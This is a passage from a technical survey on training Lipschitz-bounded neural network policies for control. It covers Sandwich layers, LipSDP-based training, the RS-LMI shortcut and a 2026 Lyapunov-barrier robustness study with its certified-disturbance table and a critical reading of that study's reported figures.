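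The entries of Ψ play the role of LipSDP's multipliers (Ψ² = T/γ), so training optimizes the weights and the proof of the Lipschitz bound together. LipSDP proves a bound of 4.12 for the small example network from the earlier sections, so a Sandwich network with γ = 4.13 can represent that policy exactly. A spectrally normalized network with the same two units would need γ of at least 6.7, even after the best rescaling. A Sandwich layer requires a matrix inverse at each training step, but after training the matrices can be multiplied out to give an ordinary network that works with any of the verifiers discussed earlier.

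Several later designs use the same slope inequality. Convex potential layers, for instance, compute

h ↦ h − (2 / ‖W‖²) W ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

which has constant at most 1 for every W. SDP-based Lipschitz layers replace the single factor 2/‖W‖² with a separate one for each unit.

### Training under semidefinite constraints

Training can also impose the LipSDP condition on an ordinary network, without changing its layers. The condition contains products of weights and multipliers, so it is not jointly convex in them. To handle this, Pauli and colleagues fix the multipliers. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, change variables instead. They split each activation into a linear part and a remainder with slopes between −1 and 1, much as the averaging method does, and obtain a condition that is jointly convex in the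 transformed weights and the multipliers.

The Lip-Loop method keeps two copies of the weights. It alternates between a gradient step that improves the first copy's performance and an SDP that makes the second copy satisfy the Lipschitz bound, while a penalty pulls the copies together. The method may not converge, and when it does, the copies agree only up to a tolerance, so the engineer should recompute the bound for the weights that the policy will use. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) avoids the alternation for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by writing the whole training problem as a convex program.

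The SDP's computation time grows with the cube of the number of units, so Abdeen and colleagues add a faster method, RS-LMI. It limits each layer separately and checks the limit only in a few random directions. The resulting bound is a layer product, although the paper presents it as equivalent to LipSDP. The paper also states that the bound holds with high probability, but the random directions stay fixed during training, so training can produce a matrix that stretches only a direction perpendicular to all of them. Such a matrix incurs no penalty, however large its norm. Computing the exact layer norms once after training removes this problem.

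### Measured trade-offs

On handwritten digits, Lip-Loop reduced the bound from 140.6 to 9.8 with no loss of accuracy (97.1%, compared with 96.5% for ordinary training). On a small two-dimensional classification task, the bound fell from 339 to 35, but accuracy fell from 96.0% to 91.2%.

Kuang and colleagues also used handwritten digits to compare the methods at fixed limits on the Lipschitz constant. ReLU networks with a penalized layer product had about 7.5 times the training loss of Sandwich networks at a limit of 10, but slightly less at a limit of 100. Replacing each ReLU with a sine and a cosine gave the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits. The pair's squared slopes always sum to 1, so the activation neither stretches nor shrinks small changes, and the layer product overestimates the Lipschitz constant by less. Test accuracy differed little, staying between 98.0% and 98.8% for every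 method and limit.

A digit classifier does not have to counteract an unstable system, so these results are weak evidence of how small L_π can be in control. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained policies to swing up a pendulum and to play Pong. Policies with smaller Lipschitz bounds were more robust to noise, disturbances and adversarial attacks. Spectral normalization severely reduced performance in undisturbed conditions, while Sandwich layers could improve robustness without this loss.

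Wei and colleagues measured how the type of layer affected the certified region. For the inverted pendulum, the region covered 59.5% of the state space with spectral normalization, 61.3% with orthogonal layers and 73.8% with Sandwich layers, compared with 23.3% for the linear-quadratic regulator. For the cart-pole, all three types of layer gave between 5.3% and 5.4%, so the type of layer probably didn't limit the region there.

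### The 2026 Lyapunov-barrier study

Wang, Wu and Singh use a small constant to make a certificate tolerate disturbances. Their policies must reach a goal without entering an unsafe set, and the certificate V must fall by at least ε at every step before the goal. Suppose a disturbance of size at most δ then shifts the next state. This raises V by at most L_V δ, so V still falls if

δ < ε / L_V

The term L_V δ plays the same role as the model-error allowance L_v βσ in the grid check. Here too, scaling V changes nothing, so the method fixes ε and then searches for the smallest limit on L_V at which training still succeeds.

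The layer-product penalty was compared with two other ways of training. One adds L_V δ to the required decrease, and the other trains on the worst disturbances that an attack can find. After training, the verifier Marabou searches for the largest δ for which the conditions provably hold. The table gives this δ, measured as the largest change in any coordinate, for a pendulum and a spacecraft docking task with four state variables.

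| Training method | Pendulum, main result | Pendulum, mean of five runs | Docking, main result | Docking, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Layer-product penalty | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |
| Larger required decrease | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Attacks during training | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 4.6 times, which refers to the rise from 0.0015 to 0.0084. That is an increase of 460%, so the new value is 5.6 times the old one. The baseline in that comparison was unusually weak, more than two standard deviations below the mean of the five repeated runs. The penalty increases the mean certified disturbance by a factor of 1.7 for the pendulum and 1.9 for docking. Training on attacks does slightly better than the penalty on the pendulum and worse on docking.

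These values come from the verifier, and the Lipschitz formula alone would prove much less. For the pendulum, ε is 0.005 and the limit on the 2-norm constant is 3, or 4.2 when converted to the largest change in any coordinate. The formula then gives δ < 0.0012, which is below even the baseline's verified value. The formula also doesn't cover disturbances that push the state across the boundary of the unsafe set, because the paper sets V to 1.2 throughout that set and V can therefore jump at the boundary. The penalty is useful here mainly because it leads training to a certificate that a direct verifier can prove robust.

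For docking, limits of 1, 2 and 3 gave certified disturbances of 0.015, 0.013 and 0.013, which differ by little more than the variation between runs. With a limit of 0.8, training did not converge within 12 hours. Reducing the required decrease from 0.01 to 0.001 lowered the certified disturbance from 0.012 to 0.003. The ratio ε / L_V would suggest such a drop, though this one was less than tenfold.

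In simulated docking with worst-case disturbances of up to 0.03, the standard controller succeeded in 41% of trials and the controller trained with the penalty succeeded in all of them. At 0.05, the rates were 34% and 83%, and the controller trained on attacks succeeded in 17%. With random disturbances of up to 0.05, every controller succeeded in every trial, so a test with random noise would not have distinguished them.
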